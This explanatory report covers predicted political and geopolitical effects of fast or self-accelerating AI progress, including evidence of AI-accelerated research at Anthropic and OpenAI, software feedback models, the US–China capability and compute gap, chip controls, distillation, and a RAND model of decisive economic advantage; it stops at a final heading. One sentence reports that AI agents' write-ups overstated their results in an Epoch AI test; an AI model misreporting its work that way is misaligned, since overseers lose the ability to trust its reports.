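# The Political and Geopolitical Consequences Predicted from Very Fast or Self-Accelerating AI Progress

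## What fast or self-accelerating AI progress means, and how near it is

Philosophers, economists and security analysts have tried for more than a decade to predict how very fast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) would affect politics. Most expect it to shift power between states, between governments and the companies that build AI, and between rulers and citizens. How much power would shift, and how suddenly, depends on how fast AI improves and what drives the improvement. Analysts have several terms for the pace and causes of this improvement, but do not always use them in the same sense.

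Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches human performance across a wide variety of tasks. Superintelligence means AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, an essay by Mitre and Predd from the American think tank RAND, uses nearly the same definition of AGI but also includes AI that exceeds human performance. Mitre and Predd consider AGI credible but not certain, and argue that a government that assumed it would never arrive would have no ideas ready if it did.

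Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of that research. Some writing, such as the essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, applies the phrase to any automation of AI research by agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves). The technology news site The Decoder reserves "full" recursive self-improvement for a system that designs its own successor without human help. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, said in June 2026 that nobody had yet built such a system. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement strong enough that each advance arrives faster than the last.

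The British statistician I. J. Good described self-accelerating AI progress in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine before 2000. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge brought the idea to a wider audience as the "technological singularity", and expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030.

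Good's argument left open whether each step would be easier or harder than the one before. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this in 2008. Yudkowsky thought a single project could quickly pull far ahead of the rest of the world, while Hanson expected many systems to improve together, as firms in an economy do. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the rate of improvement as the skill and effort going into the research divided by how hard further improvement is. He distinguished takeoffs that last decades, those that last months or years, and those that last days or less. He argued that a very fast takeoff would probably give one project a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for complete world domination.

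### Three kinds of fast progress

People use "fast AI progress" to describe three different situations. In steady fast progress, capabilities grow at a high but roughly constant pace because companies keep adding money, staff and compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI systems). In assisted acceleration, AI tools help human researchers work faster, so the pace rises. It may double and then level off, because people still choose the direction and experiments still wait for chips. In an intelligence explosion, every improvement in the tools raises the pace again.

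In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026), of the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes assisted acceleration from an explosion by asking whether the loop of AI improving AI would keep accelerating if the supply of compute stopped growing. This condition is hard to meet because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the tools must keep improving just to hold the new pace. Davidson adds that full automation of AI research would make progress much faster even if the loop failed the test. A jump in speed is therefore weak evidence of an explosion by itself.

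### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The most direct evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

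The range around that number is wide. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on an index combining many standard tests have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR's staff guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and they are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

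Outsiders cannot check a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed this evidence on the ground that it could help other developers. The case for acceleration relies on models that Anthropic has not released, and the public evidence is weaker. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds the conclusion unsurprising but concedes that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump.

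If the estimate is right, AI must be multiplying individual researchers' labour by far more than two, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Capabilities grow through better algorithms and more training compute. Growth in compute did not speed up, so algorithms must have advanced more than twice as fast as before, perhaps two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling labour alone raises the rate of discovery only by a factor of the square root of two, so a two- to threefold rise in the rate needs a four- to ninefold rise in labour. After allowing for easy ideas running out, the estimated rise in labour today is about tenfold.

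Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelvefold, which is consistent with this estimate. But the estimate still depends on a chain of assumptions based on one uncertain number, and self-reports are poor evidence of productivity. Thomas Kwa, writing in METR's *Notes*, started instead from Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI, and inferred only that coding agents more than double a researcher's output.

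Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress," which is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest earlier sustained pace, plausibly because AI is automating the research. Anthropic told investors in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that the company has already met it.

### The fall in pretraining loss

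A second piece of evidence comes from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In pretraining, a company trains a model to predict text across an enormous body of writing, before teaching it to follow instructions or solve problems. The loss measures how badly the model then predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's internal record and proposed loss as a measure that rival companies could share when setting safety standards.

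Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

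This does not mean that AI as a whole is now improving seven times as fast. Mowshowitz points out in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Lorica attributes much of that gap to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The broad capability indices also show no clear bend to match the one in the loss curve. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested in December that this mismatch may arise because models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

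In *gw's Shortform*, on the discussion site LessWrong, gw (2026) attributes the bend to a backlog of ordinary human research. gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and got the benefit of two years of research at once. If so, AI need not have contributed much. The coming year should help show which explanation is right, because gains from a backlog would run out, whereas help from improving AI should grow.

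The Anthropic estimate faces a similar doubt. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment page begun in 2024, suggests that Anthropic's doubling may be the same one-time gain arriving late. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this some support. It found that reasoning models were driving an acceleration visible in three of four capability measures by April 2026. METR's staff accept that causes other than AI probably mattered in late 2025. They still credit AI with most of the current pace, but Anthropic redacted their reasons, so outsiders cannot judge whether those reasons answer the objection.

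### What AI cannot yet do alone

AI agents look much less impressive when tested on independent invention. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, asked whether agents could discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the agents had never seen. The human technique lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempts, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, recovered 15% of that technique's gain after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 recovered 2%, and the models' write-ups overstated their results.

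This result comes from one technique and one test, and stronger models have appeared since. But it agrees with what METR's staff heard at Anthropic, which was that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, though researchers spoke of "signs of life". It is also consistent with the doubling, because a tool that writes code, runs experiments and finds bugs can greatly speed up a team without inventing anything. The evidence of late 2026 best fits AI-assisted acceleration, with progress at perhaps one and a half to two times the old pace in the company that outsiders have studied most closely, and does not yet show an intelligence explosion.

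Whether AI progress could become self-accelerating depends a good deal on compute. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that better algorithms have dominated the recent growth in capabilities, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, less than outsiders had usually assumed. If so, AI systems doing research could supply the main source of progress themselves, without waiting for new chip factories. Yet Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and even a million AI systems doing research would get stuck without the compute to run their experiments.

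Davidson assesses each link in the loop. Better models have produced far more research labour than Davidson expected. The link from labour to total research effort looks only slightly stronger than before. The doubling at Anthropic is evidence against the view that extra labour barely helps without more compute, but not against the more moderate view that compute caps the speed-up at several times today's pace. The last link, from research effort to better models, also looks a bit stronger. Davidson concludes that an explosion is more likely than it had seemed but "far from inevitable". Cotra is more alarmed, and calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. They disagree about how the loop behaves at speeds nobody has observed. Ho and Whitfill, in an essay for Epoch AI, warn that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions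 than most people realise, and call for experiments to settle it.

### Slow institutions, fast technology

Politics could come under strain well before that question is answered. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which Forethought published in March 2025, bases its case on the amount of research labour. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The number of AI systems that companies can run at a given level of ability was growing about 25-fold a year, because the cost of running them fell tenfold and the available compute rose two and a half times. While AI does a small share of the world's research, this growth barely affects the total. Once AI does as much research as humans do, the total starts to grow at roughly the AI rate. The paper concludes that a century's worth of technological progress would probably then happen in less than a decade.

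Forethought's researchers illustrate the pace by replaying the years from 1925 to 2025 ten times faster. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Events would speed up, but people would still think, argue and learn at their old speed, and elections and legislatures would keep their calendars. The researchers compare it to living through the same century of invention while awake for an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions that learn by trial and error over a lifetime would face decades of decisions in a few years. Some of those decisions would be hard to reverse, such as what to do about new weapons or who may own resources in space.

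The argument is weakest in the step from research labour to technology. The researchers expect mathematics and computer science to advance much faster than fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. Slow institutions would delay the change as well as struggle with it wherever a technology has to pass clinical trials, get building permits or meet an army's purchasing rules. The strain would therefore be greatest where software alone can alter the balance of power, most obviously in cyberattack. AI advisers might help officials keep up, though someone would still have to read the advice and decide whether to trust it. Even without an intelligence explosion, several years of assisted acceleration would be enough to put governments behind.

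Most political predictions about AI describe the same sequence of events. Faster progress may widen the gap between the leader (the state, bloc or company with the most capable AI) and the follower behind it. The leader may then turn a large lead into wealth, military strength or control over a government. Rivals and citizens who see this coming may race, sabotage, regulate or bargain. Any of these steps can fail to happen. The follower may copy each advance within months, or a technical lead may bring very little power. But governments can react before a rival gains any lead or power, since they act on what they expect it to gain, and those expectations may be wrong.

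## Whether a short lead grows or closes

The leading AI developers are only months apart, so anyone who predicts a large shift in power has to explain why a lead of months would matter. The usual explanation is that faster progress turns the same lead in time into a larger lead in effective capability. Effective capability is the amount of useful work that a developer's AI systems can do on a fixed set of chips. Suppose a follower makes the same progress as the leader, three months later. If effective capability doubles every six months, the follower is half a doubling behind, a factor of 2^(3/6), or about 1.4. If it doubles every month, the follower is three doublings behind, a factor of 8, which would take a year and a half to gain at the slower rate.

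A factor of 8 can overstate the leader's practical advantage. Two AI systems that both summarise a contract correctly are equal at that job, even if one is far better at research. The gap matters most where the leader's systems can do something that the follower's cannot do at all. The figure also depends on progress speeding up while the lag in months stays the same, and either assumption could be wrong.

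### The software feedback loop

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, 2025) sets out the best-known model of self-accelerating progress. The model assumes that AI does all the research and the supply of chips stays fixed. Doubling the software's efficiency then lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. But ideas get harder to find, so each further doubling takes more research than the one before. RAND's model of economic divergence follows a slower loop, through the whole economy.

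Whether a short lead grows or closes depends on r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

If r = 1.2, each doubling of software requires 1/1.2, or 0.83, doublings of cumulative research, so the total must grow by a factor of 2^0.83, or 1.78. Each doubling of software therefore requires 1.78 times as much research as the last. The workforce has meanwhile doubled, so the work takes 1.78/2, or 89%, of the time, and progress accelerates. If r = 0.8, each doubling requires 2.38 times as much research as the last. The workforce has still only doubled, so the work takes 19% longer, and progress slows. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

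If the first doubling takes six months, later ones take this long:

| Software doubling | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 5th | 12 months | 6 months | 3.8 months |
| 9th | 24 months | 6 months | 2.4 months |
| 13th | 48 months | 6 months | 1.5 months |

If progress accelerates (r = 1.2), the first twelve doublings take about three and a half years, and a follower three months behind then trails by a factor of 3.3. If progress slows (r = 0.8), the same doublings take more than eighteen years, and the follower then trails by about 5%.

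This assumes that the follower has as many chips as the leader. With half as many, it runs half as many AI researchers at any given level of software and takes twice as long for each doubling, so the lag in months grows too. In this model, the follower can catch up only by copying the leader or after the leader reaches a limit. Software can't improve forever, so there must be a limit and r must eventually fall below 1, but nobody knows how far away that limit is.

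### How large r is

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give the 90% intervals for these estimates as 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, of which only the last is entirely above 1. Using the averages, they calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, if r held steady and nothing else slowed it. A follower three months behind would then trail by an amount of progress that takes two and a half years at today's pace.

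That calculation uses averaged estimates in which doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of discovery. This is generous, because people who work in parallel usually duplicate some of each other's efforts. If doubling the researchers only doubled the pace, and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17.

The estimates of r may also be too high. They come from years in which companies were adding compute very quickly, and some of the progress credited to better software may have depended on that added compute. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains at high training compute and fairly small ones at low compute. With a fixed stock of chips, r would be lower than these estimates. However, most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining,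 which biases them downward.

The main objection to the model is that experiments also need compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour can replace compute, using data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model the two are strong substitutes, so an intelligence explosion could happen. The result reverses if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Researchers do extrapolate from small experiments to large models, but nobody has established how far they can do so, and the sample of four firms is small.

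Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues against using one number to measure all software progress, because that implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo a brilliant researcher. Tadepalli separates efficiency, the research that a unit of compute yields on tasks AI can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all. Improving efficiency alone leaves more and more AI workers held up by tasks that only humans can do, while improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks, so an explosion needs returns above 1 on both. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52, and gets an explosion in 49% of simulations. The true chance is probably lower, because the model leaves out the compute that experiments use. On present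 evidence, r could easily be above or below 1, and a government deciding how to treat a rival's lead will not know which.

### How followers catch up

Fast-following means catching up by imitating a leader's advance soon after it appears. It takes fewer resources than leading because the follower knows the advance is possible and can skip the dead ends. The resources needed also fall with time. According to an estimate that Chan and colleagues use, better software halves the compute needed to train a model to a given level about every four and a half months. At that rate, a follower that waits a year needs only about a sixth of the leader's compute.

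Publication used to spread most advances. Google researchers described the transformer in an open paper in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Employees who change firms also take unpublished knowledge with them. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it is now one of OpenAI's closest rivals. Theft could transfer more at once, because a trained model is a set of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working with Chinese companies. It is hard to say how much these channels help lagging developers catch up, because neither thieves nor firms that hire from rivals report what they learn.

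Governments now argue most about distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), Reuters described its use in China as spreading and warned that it could undercut American limits on chip sales. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, of distilling Anthropic's models, and The Decoder thinks Kimi's test results fit the accusation. China's commerce ministry rejects such claims as groundless, and its spokesperson called distillation a common practice that American companies use too (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times). Both sides may be partly right, because the dispute is mainly about scale and permission.

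Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, do more to bring everyone else within a few months of the United States and China than to bring China level with the United States. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by four months on average. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

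A follower can also automate its own research, which keeps its lag in months from growing, though the capability gap still widens as both sides accelerate. A leader that sells its best coding agents to the public also speeds up its rivals' research.

All these channels take time. If a follower needs three months to copy an advance and capability doubles every month, the leader will be 8 times as capable as the copy by the time it is finished. During very fast progress, followers can keep the gap from growing only if they also copy faster. Distillation is the channel most likely to speed up, since AI agents can run much of it, but it works only while the follower can query the leader's model.

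### What keeps a leader ahead

A leader can cut off that access. OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened their technical blocks on distillation, and The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that these blocks and new American rules on overseas data centres are delaying Z.ai's GLM-5.5. A company can go further and keep its best model to itself. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems for research are first used inside the companies that build them, where a lot of automation could happen without outsiders seeing it. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed is already based on models the company has not released.

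Secrecy would make fast-following hardest during an intelligence explosion, when the follower would need it most. But a company that withholds its best model gives up revenue that could have bought chips, and it still has to trust every employee who knows how the model works.

Chip export controls work more slowly. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Huawei, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia, is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while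 its advantage in computing power per gigabyte grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying these figures puts Nvidia's total output of computing power at roughly 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. Chinese chips also come with buggy, poorly documented software, so Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

Chinese companies partly get round the shortage by using data centres abroad, and Washington's latest rules target this practice. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it loses its overseas computing entirely. This is one company's expectation, reported through unnamed sources, and the complete cut-off has not happened.

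Critics of the chip controls can point out that Chinese models kept catching up while the controls were in force. Bloomberg Intelligence, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), describes Chinese firms as taking a leaner approach that may sacrifice some performance for efficiency. Supporters reply that China might have drawn level without the controls, though no one can test this. The feedback model gives a reason to expect the controls to have more effect later, because a chip shortage now mostly limits experiments and the number of customers served, but once AI does the research, it will also limit the number of researchers.

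### The gap between the United States and China

Estimates of the lead in months mostly agree. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. In April 2026 CAISI tested V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and put it about eight months behind. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at cyber skills. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that AISI found V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months for open models through most of 2025.

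Percentages make the gap look smaller. Caixin Global (2026) reports a gap of 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index in April. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from Chinese state media, gave about 3% in October. These figures do not form a single series. A difference in test scores also doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of time, and it shrinks automatically as the models near the top of the scale.

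Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, trails the best American models modestly in general ability but by far more on the hardest hacking task. In *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), Axios reported that K3 had finished ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in the text ranking of Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, and cost 40% less. A week after the release, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind in hacking. On 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of break-in, while the best American models did so on an average of 20. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. The tests were few, and the American models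 ran without the safeguards in their public versions.

Even a gap measured in months depends on the method used. The pseudonymous writer scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that models arrive in jumps and rarely have equal scores, so an analyst has to compare the follower with the nearest leading model above or below it, or fit smooth curves to both. The choice of method can nearly double the estimate. For example, Epoch AI's four-month gap between open and closed models was 8 points on its index. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take almost seven months.

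By the autumn the gap looked unstable. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) quoted the China specialist Samm Sacks calling it "narrow and fragile". In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that it could reach nine months. Four to nine months is a reasonable estimate of the gap between public models in late 2026. The gap between the best unreleased models could be wider, and no outsider has measured it.

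Comparing only the best model from each country also leaves out how many developers each country has. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three leading American developers and a changing group of dozens in China. Having more developers helps a country stay close behind the leader when one company falters, but it also divides scarce chips among more firms. Benchmarks also can't establish whether China's government is trying to reach superintelligence.

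The gap in compute is much wider. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cites Epoch AI estimates that the United States had about 70% of the world's AI compute and China about 15%, a nearly fivefold gap. Tao also cites a RAND figure that puts the gap in high-performance clusters at up to tenfold. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, one of China's largest sites, in Inner Mongolia, held Huawei chips equal to an estimated 81,000 Nvidia H100s in November 2026 and drew 170 megawatts. Epoch AI projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

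One site doesn't show how much compute a country has, and China may spread its chips over more sites. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that the H100-equivalent compares only the peak number of operations a chip can do per second, which leaves out memory and software quality. Counts of chips in China also miss whatever Chinese companies rent abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* describes that amount as unknown, because cloud providers do not publish it even if they track it. If it is large, Chinese developers have more compute than the usual estimates suggest, but they can use part of it only as long as Washington allows.

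## How an AI lead could become a lasting economic lead

A few months' lead in AI makes a country richer only if its firms use the better systems, and the country stays richer only if the extra income helps it keep the lead. Economic leads built on technology have usually faded. Britain once dominated machinery, and the United States once dominated semiconductors, until other countries copied them and invested enough to catch up. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) uses a mathematical model, built for RAND, to find the conditions under which an economic lead from AGI would last.

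Sytsma uses "decisive economic advantage" to mean a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower can no longer restore the balance. A first-mover advantage, by contrast, is a benefit from reaching a capability before rivals, and it fades unless something renews it. Sytsma's idea is narrower than Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. A country with a decisive economic advantage could far outspend its rival, but Sytsma leaves open whether it could or would use that wealth to gain military or political control.

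### The RAND model

The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower. Each makes a single product using capital, human workers and AI, and the AI can do any job a person can. The model tracks the gap between the blocs in technology (how good their AI is), deployment (how widely their economies use AI), hardware (the chips and data centres that run the AI) and capital (all other machinery and buildings). Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's amount divided by the follower's, so zero means the blocs are equal and 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much.

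The income gap is y = 0.3k + 0.7(x + z), where k, x and z are the gaps in capital, technology and deployment. The leader gets a head start of 3 to 24 months, for reasons outside the model. Once the head start has faded, the gaps change as follows, with some of Sytsma's symbols simplified:

| Gap | Change per year |
|---|---|
| Technology (x) | s × x + β × z |
| Deployment (z) | ρ × x − d × z, minus a penalty when z exceeds h |
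| Hardware (h) | μ × y − e × h |
| Capital (k) | δ × (y − k) |

The term s matters most. If s is negative, the follower copies the leader's technology faster than the leader can use it to get further ahead. At −0.14, for example, the technology gap halves every five years if nothing else affects it. If s is positive, the gap widens by itself, which is how the model represents an intelligence explosion.

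The other terms link the gaps to each other. β measures learning by doing, in which wide use of AI produces data and experience that improve the next version. ρ measures how much better AI encourages wider use. d and e are the rates at which the follower catches up in deployment and hardware. μ measures how much of a richer bloc's extra income goes into more chips and data centres. The penalty accounts for the fact that a country cannot run more AI than its chips allow, and when chips run short, learning depends on h instead of z. Ordinary capital moves at rate δ towards the level that income justifies, although in half of the simulations Sytsma lets it adjust at once.

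A lead can also grow in two ways without an intelligence explosion. One is the deployment flywheel, in which better AI leads to wider use, and wider use produces experience that makes the AI better. This can widen the gap even when technology spreads to the follower. The gap grows if β × ρ, the strengths of these two effects multiplied together, is larger than the product of the follower's two catch-up rates. For example, if the follower closes the technology gap at 15% a year and the deployment gap at 22%, the product of those rates is 0.033. Values of 0.2 for both β and ρ would be enough, because their product is 0.04.

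When chips limit how much AI each bloc can run, reinvestment in hardware becomes the main way the leader extends its lead. The leader spends part of its higher income on data centres, runs more AI, learns more from running it, and earns more again. A chip shortage slows both sides, but it protects the leader because the poorer side cannot afford to expand as fast. Slow capital markets delay this process but do not prevent it.

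### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these terms, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times over a simulated 20 years. The runs cover four lengths of head start and both speeds of capital adjustment. The table gives the percentage of runs with each outcome for the shortest and longest head starts.

| Head start | Capital adjusts | Blocs converge | Gap grows, under 100-fold | Gap reaches 100-fold |
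|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | slowly | 23.6 | 37.6 | 38.8 |
| 3 months | fast | 20.4 | 33.8 | 45.8 |
| 24 months | slowly | 20.2 | 21.4 | 58.4 |
| 24 months | fast | 21.6 | 16.4 | 62.0 |

The share of runs that converge stays at about 20% however long the head start lasts. A longer head start mainly makes divergence more extreme. In the runs that diverge without reaching the 100-fold mark, the leader is on average only about 30% richer after 20 years, a common gap between developed countries today.

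A 100-fold gap between large economies has no modern precedent. To open such a gap in two decades from an equal start, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. If it then put a tenth of its income into AI hardware, that yearly spending would be ten times the follower's annual output.

An intelligence-explosion term, meaning a positive s, is present in 96% of these extreme runs. Of the other 82 runs, hardware reinvestment accounts for 80 and the flywheel for two. The flywheel's condition is usually met, since with Sytsma's ranges β × ρ is large enough in about 86% of the draws without an explosion. It accounts for so few runs because deployment soon outruns the supply of chips, and the hardware loop then takes over. Sytsma's newsletter summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives the median time to a 100-fold gap as about 10 years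 with an explosion and 14.5 years without one. The fastest explosions reach that gap in three years.

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times richer. In "full-stack denial", the follower slows the leader's research and restricts its chips and data centres. In "ecosystem containment", it uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. Strong denial prevents a 100-fold gap in 11.5% of explosion runs and 92.8% of the others. Strong containment prevents it in 0.8% and 19.3%, respectively.

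These results depend on the policy effects Sytsma assumed. Strong denial lowers s by 0.06, but s can be as high as 0.5, so the policy usually leaves it positive. A policy that slowed the leader's research more would look more effective. The 92.8% figure comes from only about 80 runs. Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully, but this fits the explosion runs better than the other runs, where strong denial works about equally well across the early starting points.

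China, today's follower, would also probably struggle to carry out the policy. Denial requires control over the leader's supply of advanced chips, but the United States currently restricts China's supply. The results are more useful as a warning to a follower that expects to have time to respond later.

### Why the shares are not probabilities

Sytsma drew s evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in 62.5% of draws. A positive s always produces divergence in this model, whatever the other values are, so the range Sytsma chose guaranteed that most runs would diverge. Sytsma says the runs are not forecasts, but readers could easily mistake the statement that half of them end in extreme dominance for a forecast.

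About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive s, and 1,942 of those (about 78%) reached a 100-fold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 other runs, 82 (about 5%) reached a gap that large, and more than half converged. Someone who put the chance of a positive s at 20% instead of 62.5% would expect a 100-fold gap in about 20% of cases instead of 51%. The model's overall result therefore depends mostly on how likely its user already thinks an intelligence explosion is. In the model, a lasting lead is also possible without an intelligence explosion, though uncommon.

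The way the gaps grow also favours extreme results. The gaps are logarithms, so doubling one squares the ratio between leader and follower. If s is 0.25, the technology gap doubles about every 2.8 years. A leader whose technology is 1.5 times as good as the follower's would then be 2.25 times as good after 2.8 years, 5 times after 5.5 years and 26 times after 8.3 years. The equations include nothing that slows this growth, although in practice software must eventually approach its limits and a follower has more to copy as it falls further behind. Sytsma accepts that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the gap would level off, though perhaps at a very large size.

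The highest value in the range for s comes from Eth and Davidson's model of the software feedback loop. Sytsma assumes that automation makes the leader's software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters to the wider economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains after the follower imitates the leader. Under these assumptions, the technology gap would grow by about 0.5 each year. But the equation multiplies s by the size of the gap, so the yearly gain is 0.5 only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. When the lead is larger than that, the equation gives a larger yearly gain than the original calculation supports.

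The assumption that AI replaces all human labour is equally important. It covers nurses and electricians as well as programmers, so a shortage of workers never limits growth. In an appendix, Sytsma treats humans and AI as imperfect substitutes. The economies can still diverge, but the timing and size of the gap change, and the feedback through deployment is weak while AI does only a small part of the work. The model also leaves out alliances, most trade between the blocs, and the possibility that people lose control of the AI. A follower that could get technology or chips from friendly countries would be less isolated than the one in the simulations.

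### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

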